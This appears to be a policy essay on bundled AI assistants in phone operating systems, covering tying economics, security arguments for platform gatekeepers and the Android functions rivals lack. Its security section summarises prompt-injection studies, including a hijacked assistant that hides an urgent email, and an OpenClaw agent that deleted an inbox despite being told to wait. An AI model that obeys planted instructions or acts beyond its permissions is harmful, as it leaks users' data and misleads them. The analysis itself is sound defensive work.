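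If a rival develops an assistant worth 30 that also sells for 5, the system becomes worth 125 to the user, and the owner can charge that much. If the owner shuts the rival out and bundles its own assistant, it still makes 115, which is 10 less than it could make by allowing the better product. On this reasoning, a platform owner should welcome good assistants from other companies, as a games console maker welcomes good games.

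The same arithmetic applies to an assistant's values, and it shows that competition restrains an owner only from bias that users can detect. Suppose the owner biases its bundled assistant towards taxi firms that pay commission. This brings in 6 per user but makes the assistant worth 12 to the user instead of 20, so the package sells for 112 instead of 120. After adding the commission and subtracting the cost of 5, the owner makes 113, less than the 115 it would make without the bias. If users don't notice the bias, they keep paying 120 and the owner makes 121.

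### Three conditions that break the argument

The argument applies only if the operating system's owner has a price it can raise. Apple sells iPhones, so it can in principle charge more for one that runs excellent assistants from other companies. Google does not charge phone owners for Android. About half of Alphabet's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from search and related business, according to figures Xinhua reported, and Google earns most of that from advertisers.

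Suppose the operating system is free and an assistant earns 12 per user from advertising and commissions while costing 5 to run. The system's owner makes 7 if people use its own assistant and nothing if they use a rival's. It will promote its own even if users value it at 20 and the rival's at 30. The single-profit argument therefore gives more reason to trust Apple than Google with a bundled assistant, although Apple also earns from services and from Google's payments for search.

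It also assumes that rivals can supply an equally good assistant next year, whatever happens this year. Michael Whinston's *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (1990) showed that when rivals need many customers to cover their costs, a seller can profit from tying by taking so many customers from a rival that the rival leaves the market. This works if the second product also has buyers who don't need the first, because the seller then faces less competition for them too. Assistants meet that condition, since people use Gemini on iPhones and laptops as well as on Android. Whinston also found that the seller has to commit to the tie, or it will be tempted to abandon it once the rival cuts its price. Building an assistant into the operating system is such a commitment.

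Learning from users' conversations would make the number of customers matter even more, and Scott Morton fears it could tip the market towards Google. For ordinary conversation, though, OpenAI currently has this advantage, probably more than any other company. For agents, the useful records are those of how people carry out tasks from one step to the next. Kapoor and colleagues expect platform companies to benefit from this workflow data. A phone's owner might open a message, copy an address into a taxi app and then move a calendar entry. The company behind the operating system can more easily observe the whole sequence than the maker of a single app, if its privacy rules allow it to.

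Finally, an assistant may threaten the operating system itself. Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman's *The Strategic Use of Tying to Preserve and Create Market Power in Evolving Industries* (2002) examines this kind of threat, with Microsoft's treatment of the Netscape browser in mind. A company that starts with an add-on can later compete with the main product, or make it easier for others to, so the monopolist has a reason to block the add-on even at a loss.

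In the example, the owner makes 125 this year if it lets in the rival's assistant, which is worth 30. But suppose that by next year people do everything through that assistant and hardly care which system runs underneath, so the owner can charge only 40. It then makes 165 over the two years. If it shuts the rival out and keeps its position, it makes 115 each year, which is 10 less this year but 75 more next year, for a total of 230.

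Kapoor and colleagues predict that separate agents for email, groceries and money will eventually merge into a single digital concierge able to use any app, and they see agents as an unprecedented chance to unseat today's platforms. The single-profit argument is hard to use for people who hope AI will bring down the incumbents, because the more realistic that hope is, the stronger the incumbents' reason to keep rival agents out.

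### Chatting and acting

The main reply to the competition view is that the figures measure conversation, which works well in any app. An assistant that books a taxi needs access that the operating system controls. Scott Morton concludes that a rival installed as an ordinary app is unlikely to succeed, because it cannot do the most useful things users expect. The European Commission, explaining its July decision on Android, likewise called Gemini "uniquely placed" as assistants become a main way of using a phone.

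Scott Morton's prediction is already wrong about chatbots, since ChatGPT has succeeded on a very large scale as an ordinary app, but it may still be right about agents. The usage figures count weekly users rather than actions, so someone who asks for a soup recipe counts the same as someone whose assistant reads a text message, finds the clinic and orders a car. ChatGPT could keep its 1.2 billion users even if people use Gemini and Siri AI for tasks like the second.

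Rivals can partly bypass the phone's operating system. By 2025, as Kapoor and colleagues noted, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all released agents that could operate a web browser or a virtual computer. Such an agent can order a taxi from the firm's website without using the taxi app. But the user must supply the clinic's address if it is in a text message, and the website must give the agent access. OpenAI is now rolling out Dots, which Faisal describes as an always-on agent, to paying users worldwide. Whether Dots succeeds will be better evidence about agents than another usage figure for ChatGPT.

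Outside agents can do far more on desktop computers than on phones, and few people use Copilot as their main assistant even though it is built in. This is partial evidence that withholding functions from outside agents matters more than preinstallation, although Copilot may have been a weaker product.

The single-profit argument also makes Apple's behaviour on phones harder to explain. If Apple gains when other companies' assistants work well on the iPhone, it should want users to be able to open them with the side button, yet it allows this only in Japan. Either one of the exceptions applies, perhaps because Apple fears an assistant that would make the iPhone easier to leave, or Apple refuses access for a reason other than excluding competitors, such as security, which is the reason it gives.

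## The case that security requires a gatekeeper

The security argument is that someone has to vet any AI agent that can read messages, spend money and control other apps, and that the operating system's maker is best placed to do it. Apple and Google both argued this in 2026. In its June statement on Siri AI, Apple objected to giving every assistant direct access to private data and the ability to operate other apps. It noted that researchers had already shown how attackers could hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos.

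Google made its fullest case for a gatekeeper in August, in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* by Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), two of the people in charge of Android's security. They argue that Google and the phone makers know more than anyone else about current threats and answer to users when something goes wrong, while other developers have weaker reasons to keep a phone safe. They want Google and the phone makers to keep the power to approve, suspend and remove agents, but would take outside experts' advice about which ones to admit.

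Both companies have a commercial interest in this conclusion. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, calls Google's privacy and security arguments overstated, and Tech Policy Press' *Google and Apple's Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-In on Security and Privacy* describes such language as a way to protect closed platforms. But their commercial interest doesn't make the companies wrong about the danger, which researchers have now measured.

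### Prompt injection

An agent's model receives the user's request, its developer's instructions and whatever the agent has just read as a single body of text. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the model cannot tell these apart. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by putting text where the agent will come across it, such as in an email or on a web page, and the agent treats the text as an instruction. An attacker who can send the phone's owner a message can do this without access to the phone.

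The harm that follows depends on what else the agent can do. Willison, in *Apple Is Delaying the 'More Personalized Siri' Apple Intelligence Features*, warned that the worst combination is access to private data, which an attacker can steal; exposure to text from strangers, which can carry the attacker's instructions; and tools for taking action, which can send the data out or do damage. An assistant that only sets timers has none of these, but one that finds a clinic's address in a text message, knows the user's home address and pays for a taxi has all three.

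In *MobileWorldSafety*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six agents on 142 tasks in 13 real Android apps. The user's request was always harmless, but the researchers had planted hostile text where the agent would naturally look, such as in a message, a web page or a calendar entry. They then checked the state of the phone, for example whether an email had gone to the attacker, and used another AI model to judge unclear cases. When the agents reached the planted text, the attacks wholly or partly succeeded between 40.4% and 66.9% of the time.

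Google's Gemini-3-Pro had the highest rate. It carried out all or part of the attack in 87 of 130 cases and safely finished the user's task in only 39. A small specialised agent had the lowest rate, but it failed to reach the planted text in 53 of its 142 tasks, so it may have been less capable rather than safer. The researchers gave the agents no extra safety instructions in this test, though a commercial product would probably have some.

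*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable the models are in a single exchange, not an estimate of how often attacks occur.

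The percentages from the two tests are not comparable because the phone test counted tasks, while the competition counted attempts, many of them by people who were still experimenting. A low success rate per attempt also offers limited reassurance, because an attacker can easily send another email. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

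Apple (2026) reproduced the competition's results in its May response to the European Commission's draft rules for opening Android to rival assistants. The results support Apple's claim that no agent is immune, but they count against the idea that platform owners' agents deserve more trust. In both tests the model that was easiest to hijack came from Google, which would do the vetting on Android. The most resistant model in the competition came from Anthropic, which has no operating system. Several of the competition's organisers work for Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta and none for Google, but contestants did not know which model they were attacking, and the phone test came from a laboratory in Shanghai. Neither test covered the finished Gemini assistant, which may have protections beyond the model's own.

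### What an operating system can enforce

A phone's operating system keeps apps separate, so an attacker who takes over a game gets only what the game has access to. An agent that works across apps needs exceptions to that separation, and Apple warned in its May response that a hijacked agent could use them to reach the rest of the phone.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, gives some idea of what happens when nobody is in charge of those openings. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 recorded vulnerabilities in OpenClaw since its release in November 2025. The malware-scanning service VirusTotal also found hundreds of malicious add-ons for it. Pirch and colleagues examined OpenClaw and three similar agents and found that all four mixed trusted and untrusted text in the model's working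 memory. They concluded that long-established operating-system methods could fix many of the weaknesses, although some of what these agents do is insecure by design.

Li and colleagues reached a similar view after checking AI agents, mainly ones that write software, for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. They found 65 missing and only 11 fully present. Rules written into a model's instructions failed all their tests for a reliable safeguard, because other text can override them. A safeguard has to sit outside the model, where nothing the model produces can alter or bypass it. The operating system is an obvious place to put one, which is a good technical reason to give its maker some role.

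**Controls on an agent that orders a taxi**

| Control | What the operating system can enforce | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | The agent can open the taxi app but not the banking app | Whether the agent enters the right destination |
| Permission | The agent can read the calendar only if the user agrees | Whether the user understands the request |
| Confirmation | No payment goes through until the user taps a button | Whether the user checks the details first |
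| Log | The phone records every app the agent opens and every action it takes | Whether anybody reads the record |
| Revocation | The agent loses its access when the user or platform owner withdraws it | Any harm it has already done |

A platform owner can apply all these controls to someone else's agent. In *AOHP*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a modified version of Android that does this. It gives the agent labels in place of private details. An agent ordering a taxi would receive a label meaning "home address", and a trusted part of the system would enter the real address in the taxi app after checking the rules and, where necessary, asking the user. The system also tracks where each private detail goes. When Zhao and colleagues tested it with OpenClaw on 30 tasks of their own design, the average completion rate was 76%, compared with 54% on ordinary Android. Their evidence on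 security is weaker because it comes from case studies on a prototype. Still, the results suggest that a system can restrict an outside agent without making it useless.

No operating system can reliably judge whether the user wanted an action. Suppose the agent acts on a false message that the clinic has moved. It opens the taxi app, enters an address and orders a car, all actions the user has allowed. In one of the competition's scenarios, the user asked an assistant to check for urgent email, and the hijacked assistant marked a message about a critical deadline as read and left it out of its summary. Marking email as read is an ordinary action, so nothing in the phone's log would look strange.

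Asking the user to confirm works well when an agent books a taxi, because the screen shows the destination and fare, so a mistake is easy to spot. It works less well for broad permissions. Apple's response cites a study by Yuhao Wu and colleagues in which 205 people decided what data AI agents could use. None made appropriate choices throughout, and 90% shared more data than the task needed. When an agent wrongly described unnecessary data as required, 78% went along with it. Apple uses this to argue that consent alone cannot protect users of rival assistants, but people would presumably choose no better when Apple asks whether they want Siri AI.

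### The platform owner's own assistant

Siri AI, Gemini and Copilot also read text from strangers and have access to private data. *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* describes how researchers at RSAC, the company behind the RSA security conference, got past the protections on the AI model built into Apple's devices in 76 of 100 tests. AppleInsider's *On-device Apple Intelligence vulnerable to prompt injection techniques* reports that Apple then strengthened its defences in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4, and that nobody had found evidence of real attacks. Apple's response to the Commission lists another case, a flaw disclosed in January that let attackers extract personal data through Microsoft's Copilot.

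Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* reports Apple's claim that its architecture limits these risks in ways a competitor's might not. That may be true, since Apple controls every layer and can fix them together. If so, that is a reason to ask rivals to meet the same standard, provided that Apple explains the standard and shows that Siri AI meets it.

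Apple's position is harder to defend because Siri AI did reach Macs in the European Union. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* points out that the Mac is relatively unrestricted and that people can install all sorts of outside software on it. Agents from other companies already operate Macs directly, and many owners keep the same emails, messages and photos there as on their phones.

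Apple could answer in two ways. The first is that phones are more attractive to criminals, and Kleidermacher and Liderman do describe them as the primary target. The second is that openness on the Mac has risks. One of the incidents in Apple's response involved a director at Meta who had told OpenClaw to wait for confirmation, but it deleted an entire email inbox. The news headline that Apple cites quotes the director as having to run to a Mac mini. The Mac therefore doesn't prove that outside agents are safe, but it does show that Apple lets customers decide whether to take the risk on their computers while making that decision for them on their phones.

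The iPhone is also less closed than Apple's argument implies. The Mac developer and blogger Tsai (2026) notes in *No Siri AI in EU* that people can already install email and calendar apps that use AI. These apps connect directly to the user's mail server, which Tsai considers riskier than letting an assistant search messages already on the phone. By this account, Apple is mainly making access inconvenient, except for iMessage, which other apps cannot read. But unlike an assistant built into the phone, an email app with AI cannot also operate the taxi app.

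### Who should do the vetting

Even if someone must vet agents, it need not be the company that makes the operating system. On Android, phone makers already do some of this work, as Google stressed in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, its reaction to the Commission's July decision. Samsung, for example, can allow Perplexity into its phones after doing its own checks. An independent body could do similar checks for everyone.

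Some critics of the EU's approach support this idea. EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a briefing from a network of free-market think tanks, proposes two levels of access for assistants. Any app would get ordinary access, but deep system access would require certification under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. Some of the expertise needed for certification already exists. The 12 security specialists who signed Google's August statement include people from DEKRA and TrustCB, which certify products.

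Those specialists were supporting Google's call for caution, and there are practical reasons for it. Kleidermacher and Liderman observe that standards bodies have barely started on agents. A European standard for AI security appeared only in December 2025 and does not address the threats specific to agents. A certificate also describes an agent only as it was on the day of the test, and the agent's developer may change the model a month later. An outside certifier would not have Google's live information about attacks.

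These arguments support letting the platform owner suspend an agent quickly during an attack. They give weaker support for letting the owner decide which agents to admit, because that decision is rarely urgent and the owner usually has a competing product. Apple says it has every incentive to protect its users, and it probably does, since a wave of thefts through hijacked assistants would damage the iPhone's reputation. But its wish to avoid blame and its possible gain from weaker competition both push it towards refusing access, so even an owner that sincerely cares about security will tend to refuse too often.

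### The case for keeping every agent out by default

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, objects to the platform owners' agents as well as their rivals'. Signal encrypts each message so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read it. An agent with access to the screen or the app's contents reads the message after the phone has decrypted it, so the encryption no longer keeps it private. In Fortune's *AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging* (2025), Whittaker called the way companies were building agents into operating systems "very reckless". By June 2026 Whittaker was describing Microsoft's Copilot agents as a backdoor, according to The Next Web's *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'*.

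Whittaker and her Signal colleague Udbhav Tiwari set out the argument in a talk transcribed in Learning Library's *Velvet Glove Coup*. They say that agents need as much data as possible to be useful and have to act without asking permission at each step. Planning a trip from Paris to Berlin might take hundreds of separate operations involving a bank account, a calendar and identity documents, and someone who approves the trip cannot meaningfully approve each one. Small errors also accumulate, so an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake, if the errors are independent.

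Their main example is Recall, a Windows feature that Microsoft announced in 2024. Recall takes a picture of the screen every few seconds and builds a searchable record, so a user can later find, for example, a restaurant a friend mentioned. The record can include decrypted Signal messages. After security experts protested, Microsoft postponed the release until 2025, made the feature optional and required a fingerprint, face or PIN check to use it. Tiwari considers these changes insufficient because malware can still easily extract the record once the computer's owner has logged in.

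Microsoft's Recall only observes, so it is not an agent, but it shows a weakness in the case for a gatekeeper. The risk came from the platform owner's own feature, so vetting outside developers would not have prevented it. Outsiders found the problem and pressed Microsoft to change the design.

Recall affects people who never agreed to it, because when one person switches it on, it also stores what their friends have written. Apple raises the same objection to rival assistants, saying that one user's consent cannot justify endangering that user's contacts. The objection applies equally to Siri AI, which indexes messages that other people sent, although keeping the index on the device reduces the danger.

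Whittaker and Tiwari want operating systems to keep agents out of apps unless the apps' developers agree, and to show users a readable log of what agents do. Blocking agents by default is sensible for a private messaging app, but as a general rule it would let large companies keep agents out for their own reasons. Amazon, which is suing Perplexity over its shopping agent, could block every assistant that compares prices and call it a security measure. Whittaker and Tiwari also concede that an agent with less data can do less, and many users will accept some risk for a more capable assistant.

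### Which restrictions security supports

The test results justify keeping deep access off until a user has chosen an assistant and someone competent has checked it. They also justify requiring confirmation before an agent spends money or sends a message, and having a quick way to cut off a hijacked agent. Continuous access to the screen or microphone calls for the most caution because it also captures other people's words. The evidence gives no reason to exempt Gemini, Siri AI or Copilot from any of these rules.

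Google has a fair complaint about exceptions to vetting. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* that the Commission says its July decision contains "robust safeguards". Kleidermacher and Liderman reply that the decision lets users bypass the vetting altogether, which scammers could exploit by talking a victim through the steps. The developer Kyle Howells, quoted by Tsai, wants users to keep the choice and would accept a large warning, a separate settings screen and a restart. These hurdles would slow a scammer down, but a patient one could still coach a victim through them.

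Security is not a reason to reserve a function for the built-in assistant when a rival could use it under the same controls. The iPhone's side button is a clear example, because users press it deliberately and Apple already lets rivals use it in Japan. The real concerns in Apple's response about apps that listen constantly for a spoken phrase do not apply to the button. An app might keep recording after the user finishes speaking, but Apple could limit the recording without withholding the button.

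Security can justify refusing to connect an assistant to a taxi app that leaks card numbers, but it can't justify excluding a firm for not paying a commission.

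## What the built-in assistant can do that a rival cannot

Suppose an Android user has a text message on screen with a clinic's address and wants a taxi there. On a recent phone, Gemini can do almost all of this errand. In late 2026, ChatGPT could do little on the same phone beyond discussing it.

### One taxi, two assistants

In *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026), Google introduced a feature that lets a phone's owner book a ride by holding down the power button and asking Gemini. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* explains what happens next. Gemini first checks whether it can use a connected app, meaning a service the owner has already linked to it. If it can't, it uses screen automation to operate the taxi app by tapping and typing, as a person would. The first time, the owner decides whether to permit this, choosing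 "always", "ask every time" or "do not allow". If permitted, Gemini opens the taxi app in a virtual window, enters the destination and picks a type of ride. 9to5Google reports that Google processes the window's contents in the cloud. The owner can watch, take over or do something else on the phone, and confirms the booking at the end.

Few people have Gemini's task automation yet. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* that it began in March with six apps, including Uber and Lyft, and that by November Google was extending it from the United States and Korea to Britain, India and Japan. It works only on some recent phones. Google advises against using it in emergencies and holds the user responsible for Gemini's mistakes, including unwanted purchases. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) tried it on rides, food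 and groceries and found it imperfect but "quite futuristic".

Now the owner tries ChatGPT. Android lets people make it the default assistant, but *ChatGPT is eyeing Gemini's job on Android* (Mehta and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports that even then it offers only spoken conversation and written answers. The owner has to read out or paste the clinic's address. ChatGPT can compare taxi firms and perhaps supply a link, but the owner has to book the taxi.

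Some of this gap exists because OpenAI hasn't finished its own features. Mehta and AssembleDebug found unreleased code in the ChatGPT app for making calls, sending texts and reading the screen, all with the user's permission. With these features, ChatGPT could pick up the clinic's address by itself. But such permissions have limits. The music code would let ChatGPT pause or resume a track that is already playing, but not open a music app or choose a song. To book a taxi, ChatGPT would have to open the taxi app and work through several screens, and Google has so far not let other companies use the function for that.

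Anthropic took a different approach with Claude Duet, an agent it launched in October as a trial for paying subscribers (Sharma, *Google's Gemini Intelligence has a new Android competitor*, 2026). Duet runs on a remote virtual machine, so it keeps working when the phone is off. It can watch a Gmail account and put a destination into Google Maps, but it is not deeply integrated with Android and cannot operate the phone's own controls (Grush, *5 AI agents you can actually use on Android in 2026*, 2026). It might be able to order the taxi through a website, if the firm accepts agents there.

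### Eleven functions in four groups

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 Android functions that an assistant needs, in four groups: opening the assistant, getting information about the user's situation, acting in apps, and using the phone's computing resources. The table combines the Commission's account with Scott Morton's description of who could use each function.

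**Android functions and access to them, 2026**

| Function | What it does | Who had access | What a rival loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button or bar | Opens a service on top of the current screen, with knowledge of what is there | Google's own services | The user must find its app and describe the screen |
| Wake word | Opens an assistant by voice, even with the display off | Google's assistants; Perplexity on some Samsung phones, by agreement | Hands-free use while driving or cooking |
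| Central store of app data | Searches what many apps have saved on the phone | The default assistant only | One search across apps |
| Context-aware suggestions | Offers help unprompted, such as a booking number during a call | Google | The chance to help before the user asks |
| Live sensor data | Supplies a continuous feed from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | Google, on better terms than others | Events between one request and the next |
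| App Functions | Runs an action that another app offers | Gemini and a few approved callers | Direct booking with the taxi app |
| Screen automation | Taps and types in another app in the background | Google's own services | Any way to operate an app that offers no such action |
| System settings | Changes brightness, Bluetooth and so on | Google, on better terms than others | Control of the phone itself |
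| Google's on-device models | Process text and speech without the cloud | Google, and others in part | A guarantee of equal performance |
| A rival's own on-device model | Does the same with a model of the rival's choice | Rivals, on worse terms than Google | Speed, and sharing the model with other apps |
| Background running | Continues a task while the user does something else | Rivals, on worse terms than Google | Reliable completion of long tasks |

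Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the Commission's decision, treats the four groups as stages of a loop and argues that a gap at any one of them would make competition on merit unrealistic. The taxi example suggests that some gaps matter much more than others. A user can tap an icon if the button is missing, or paste in a missing address. But if the assistant cannot operate the taxi app, the user has to do the job the assistant was meant to do.

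### Opening the assistant

Phones listen for a wake word with a small, low-power chip. It compares incoming sound with a stored pattern and wakes the main processor only when it finds a match, so the phone can listen all day without running down its battery. Scott Morton reports that Google has kept this chip closed to other developers. An ordinary app would have to keep the microphone and main processor running, which uses far more power, and Android restricts this for apps in the background.

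This makes a rival less convenient but still usable, since many people already talk to ChatGPT by opening its app. Losing the long press on the home button matters more for the taxi errand, because the press both opens Google's service and gives it the contents of the screen, including the clinic's address.

### Reading the phone

To complete a request, an assistant may need to find an appointment in a calendar, an address in an email and the name of a trusted driver in a notes app. Android has a central store, AppSearch, where apps can save data for an assistant to search all at once. A rival without access to AppSearch has to connect to each app separately, and some apps offer no way to connect.

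Gemini also uses this kind of information before the user asks. Grush describes it reading notifications, emails and screenshots, and showing a concert ticket as the user walks into the hall. It could one day offer the taxi as soon as the clinic's message arrives. A rival that has to wait for a request would then often be too late, even if it had a better model and offered a cheaper taxi.

### A role that only one assistant can hold

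Access to AppSearch comes with the role of default assistant, which only one app can hold at a time on Android. A user who gives the role to ChatGPT takes it away from Gemini.

Suppose a user rates ChatGPT 9 out of 10 for conversation and 3 for errands, and Gemini 6 for conversation and 8 for errands. Using each for what it does best gives a total of 17. If one of them must have the role for both purposes, Gemini wins by 14 to 12, so its advantage in errands also gives it the better position for conversation, even though the user prefers to talk to ChatGPT. The user can still open ChatGPT as an ordinary app, but without the quick access or the central store of data.

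Reserving deep access for the built-in assistant is a design choice. Two email apps on one phone can both read the same inbox, and the user can switch between them at any time. Security is a reason to limit how many assistants have deep access, but the limit could be two or three.

The default assistant role is also worth less to a rival than to Google. Making ChatGPT the default, for example, does not give it screen automation. Users who switch therefore lose some of what Gemini can do without getting the same from its replacement, which is a good reason to keep Gemini as the default. The European Commission has ordered Google to stop making access depend on the default role, starting next year.

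### Acting in other apps

Android gives an approved assistant two ways to act in an app. The faster is App Functions. A taxi firm, for example, can add a function to its app for booking a ride, with slots for the pickup point, destination and time. Android keeps a register of these functions, which the assistant searches. The assistant chooses a function and fills in the slots, and the taxi app makes the booking and returns the result. Android Authority gives Uber's ride booking as a possible example.

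The pseudonymous developer utzcoz (2026) read Android's published source code in March and traced what happens to such a request. The caller must first be on a list of approved agents. Android then checks the caller's identity, any restrictions set by an employer, the caller's permissions and whether the function is active. It also keeps a seven-day record of calls. According to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, any developer can add functions to an app and test them, but during the experimental phase "only a limited number of apps and system agents" can use the whole system. As of May, even Gemini's connection to it was in a private trial. Google has said that App Functions cover tasks in 25 apps, so this route is still limited for everyone.

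The slower way is screen automation, which Android provides through a framework called Computer Control. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026), Google's announcement of both methods, presents it as a way to reach apps whose developers have done no work for AI agents. The assistant gets a virtual display with a virtual touchscreen and keyboard. It takes a screenshot, decides where to tap, taps, and waits for the screen to settle before taking another. In the version that utzcoz examined, the wait was two seconds after a tap or a piece of typing and three after opening an app. Opening an app and making a booking with eight taps and two pieces of typing would therefore involve 23 seconds of waiting, plus the model's processing time. Google's engineers had marked this timing as temporary.

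Only apps with a digital signature that Android already recognises can use Computer Control. Apart from that check, utzcoz describes nothing that only Gemini could use. The framework opens apps, sends taps and returns pictures, and would do this for any approved agent. Google therefore needs to develop little new technology to admit a rival, but it has to decide which agents to approve and what evidence of safety to require.

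Android's accessibility service, an older feature meant for people with disabilities, lets an app read the screen and press buttons in other apps. A rival agent could use it to order a taxi, but Google Play's rules forbid apps from using it to plan and carry out actions on their own.

Google also decides which apps Gemini may operate. Siddiqui found a list that Google sends to phones from its servers. In mid-November it had 114 apps for the standard version of Android 17 and 20 more for a test version. On its public pages, Google says only that the feature works with "select apps". In India the list includes the food-delivery service Zomato. When Siddiqui asked Gemini to order a meal from Zomato, it found the restaurant, chose the dish and portion, and stopped for payment. Gemini cannot operate Zomato's rival Swiggy, which is not on the list. The Indian ride-hailing firm Rapido is on the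 list, but Gemini cannot use the app of a taxi firm that isn't, even if that firm's fares are lower.

Google may not have tested Swiggy yet, or Swiggy may have declined. Either way, Gemini's users cannot order from Swiggy this way, even if the model would otherwise have picked it, just as Siri AI could not book with a taxi firm that lacked an approved connection. Permissions therefore affect sellers as much as they affect rival assistants.

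### Running on the phone

The fourth group matters least for booking a taxi, because most of the demanding computation happens in the cloud. An on-device model is useful when the connection is poor, when a reply must be instant or when the data is too private to send away. Sources differ on how closed this group was. Scott Morton, writing about the Commission's draft in July, says that Google reserved the system service behind its Gemini Nano model for itself. According to the Commission's account of the final decision, other developers could already use the preinstalled models and will now get the same performance as Google. Both can be right if outsiders could use Gemini Nano to summarise a text but could not use the service to run their own models.

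A more practical obstacle is that Android restricts what ordinary apps can do in the background, so an agent running on the phone may stall when the user switches to another app. Duet avoids this by running on Anthropic's computers. Of the four groups, computing resources are the easiest for a rival to replace from outside the phone.

### The iPhone and Windows

Apple's counterpart to App Functions is App Intents, which it introduced in 2022. A taxi firm can describe an action in its app, which Siri, the Shortcuts app and the iPhone's search can then run. OpenAI can offer ChatGPT's actions to Siri in the same way, but ChatGPT has no equivalent way to run the taxi app's actions. It can open the app through a link, perhaps with the destination filled in, but it cannot see what happens next or press anything. Apple also doesn't give outside apps anything like Computer Control. It is more generous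 with computing resources, since from iOS 26 any developer can use its main on-device model for free.

As an alternative to opening these functions directly, Apple suggested in its May response to the Commission that a rival assistant could send its request to a trusted agent inside the operating system, which would check the request and carry it out. Users would have equivalent ways to open rival assistants, which would compete on the quality of their AI. ChatGPT could then get the taxi booked without seeing the user's messages, which would be a real gain in privacy. But Apple would keep all of its control over permissions, because its agent would carry out every request and rivals could do only what Apple had already provided for on the phone.

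Windows has long let programs read the screen and send clicks and keystrokes to other programs, so outside agents could operate PCs years before they could operate phones. In November 2025 Microsoft added a more orderly method, called agent connectors, to a preview version of Windows. A connector describes what a program can do, using the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic for linking AI models to tools. Windows keeps a register of connectors, and Microsoft supplied the first ones for files and settings. Microsoft also began testing a separate workspace in which an agent has its own account and limited access to the user's folders. These features were off unless an administrator turned them on.

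Microsoft presented the connectors as open to other companies' agents. But it sets the conditions for the register, and those conditions could become a means of control if programs stopped working well with agents that use the older methods of looking at the screen and clicking. For now, an agent that Microsoft leaves out can still use those methods. On Android, an agent distributed as an ordinary Play store app has no comparable fallback if Google leaves it out of Computer Control.

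### Apps and websites that refuse

Suppose Google gave ChatGPT every function that Gemini has. The taxi firm could still turn it away.

In December 2025, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and the phone maker ZTE sold a trial phone on which ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, had system-level permission to read the screen and press buttons in other apps. Within days, users reported that the messaging app WeChat had logged them out, and ByteDance withdrew Doubao's ability to operate it. Shopping and payment apps also resisted Doubao, and ByteDance then restricted what the assistant could do in financial apps and some games. Doubao still could not complete many ordinary errands, even though ZTE had given ByteDance almost all the access that rivals want from Google.

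WeChat's owner, Tencent, has its own assistant and so a motive to keep Doubao out. It also has a better argument than most companies for doing so. An agent inside a messaging account reads other people's messages, and Zhang and Xu point out in *Delegation Rights* (2026) that those people may be unsure whether a reply comes from their friend or from a machine.

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is about shopping, where less of other people's private information is at stake. Amazon sued in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things there. In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, reasoning that Perplexity had the customer's permission but not Amazon's. An appeals court soon put the order on hold. That November, Grush reported that Amazon still had no interest in admitting agents such as Duet.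 Walmart, by contrast, had built a gateway for them.

A rival assistant on Android therefore needs permission from the user, Google and the taxi firm, while Gemini needs it only from the user and the firm. The need for the firm's permission also limits Google's power, since a company as large as Amazon can refuse Gemini. But a local taxi firm lacks that leverage because it depends on the Play store for its app and on Google Maps for its customers, so it may be more willing to refuse a start-up's assistant than Google's.

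### A right to delegate

Zhang and Xu propose a "delegation right" that would let a customer who may log in to Amazon and buy a kettle send an agent to do it instead. The right has four limits. The customer can withdraw the agent's permission at any time. The agent acts in the customer's name and does not take over the account. It may do only what the customer could already do by hand and has told it to do. The right covers only how these things are done, so it does not entitle the agent to extra data or a special connection.

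The economic argument is that a service's ability to shut out agents can discourage investment in them. An agent's maker has to adapt it to each service, and that work is worth little elsewhere. If the service's owner can block the agent afterwards, the owner can demand most of the gain in exchange for access. The maker foresees this and may never start the work.

Zhang and Xu model the bargaining with the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a joint gain. Each party gets the average of what it adds when it joins the others, taken over every possible order of joining. In a hypothetical example, automated shopping is worth 12 and needs the customer, the agent's maker and the shop. If the shop has a veto, the parties produce nothing until all three have joined, so each gets 4. If the customer has a delegation right, the customer and the agent's maker can produce 6 without the shop's cooperation,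 so they get 5 each and the shop gets 2. If adapting the agent costs its maker 4.5, the maker goes ahead only when the right exists. Under the veto, the parties lose a net gain of 7.5.

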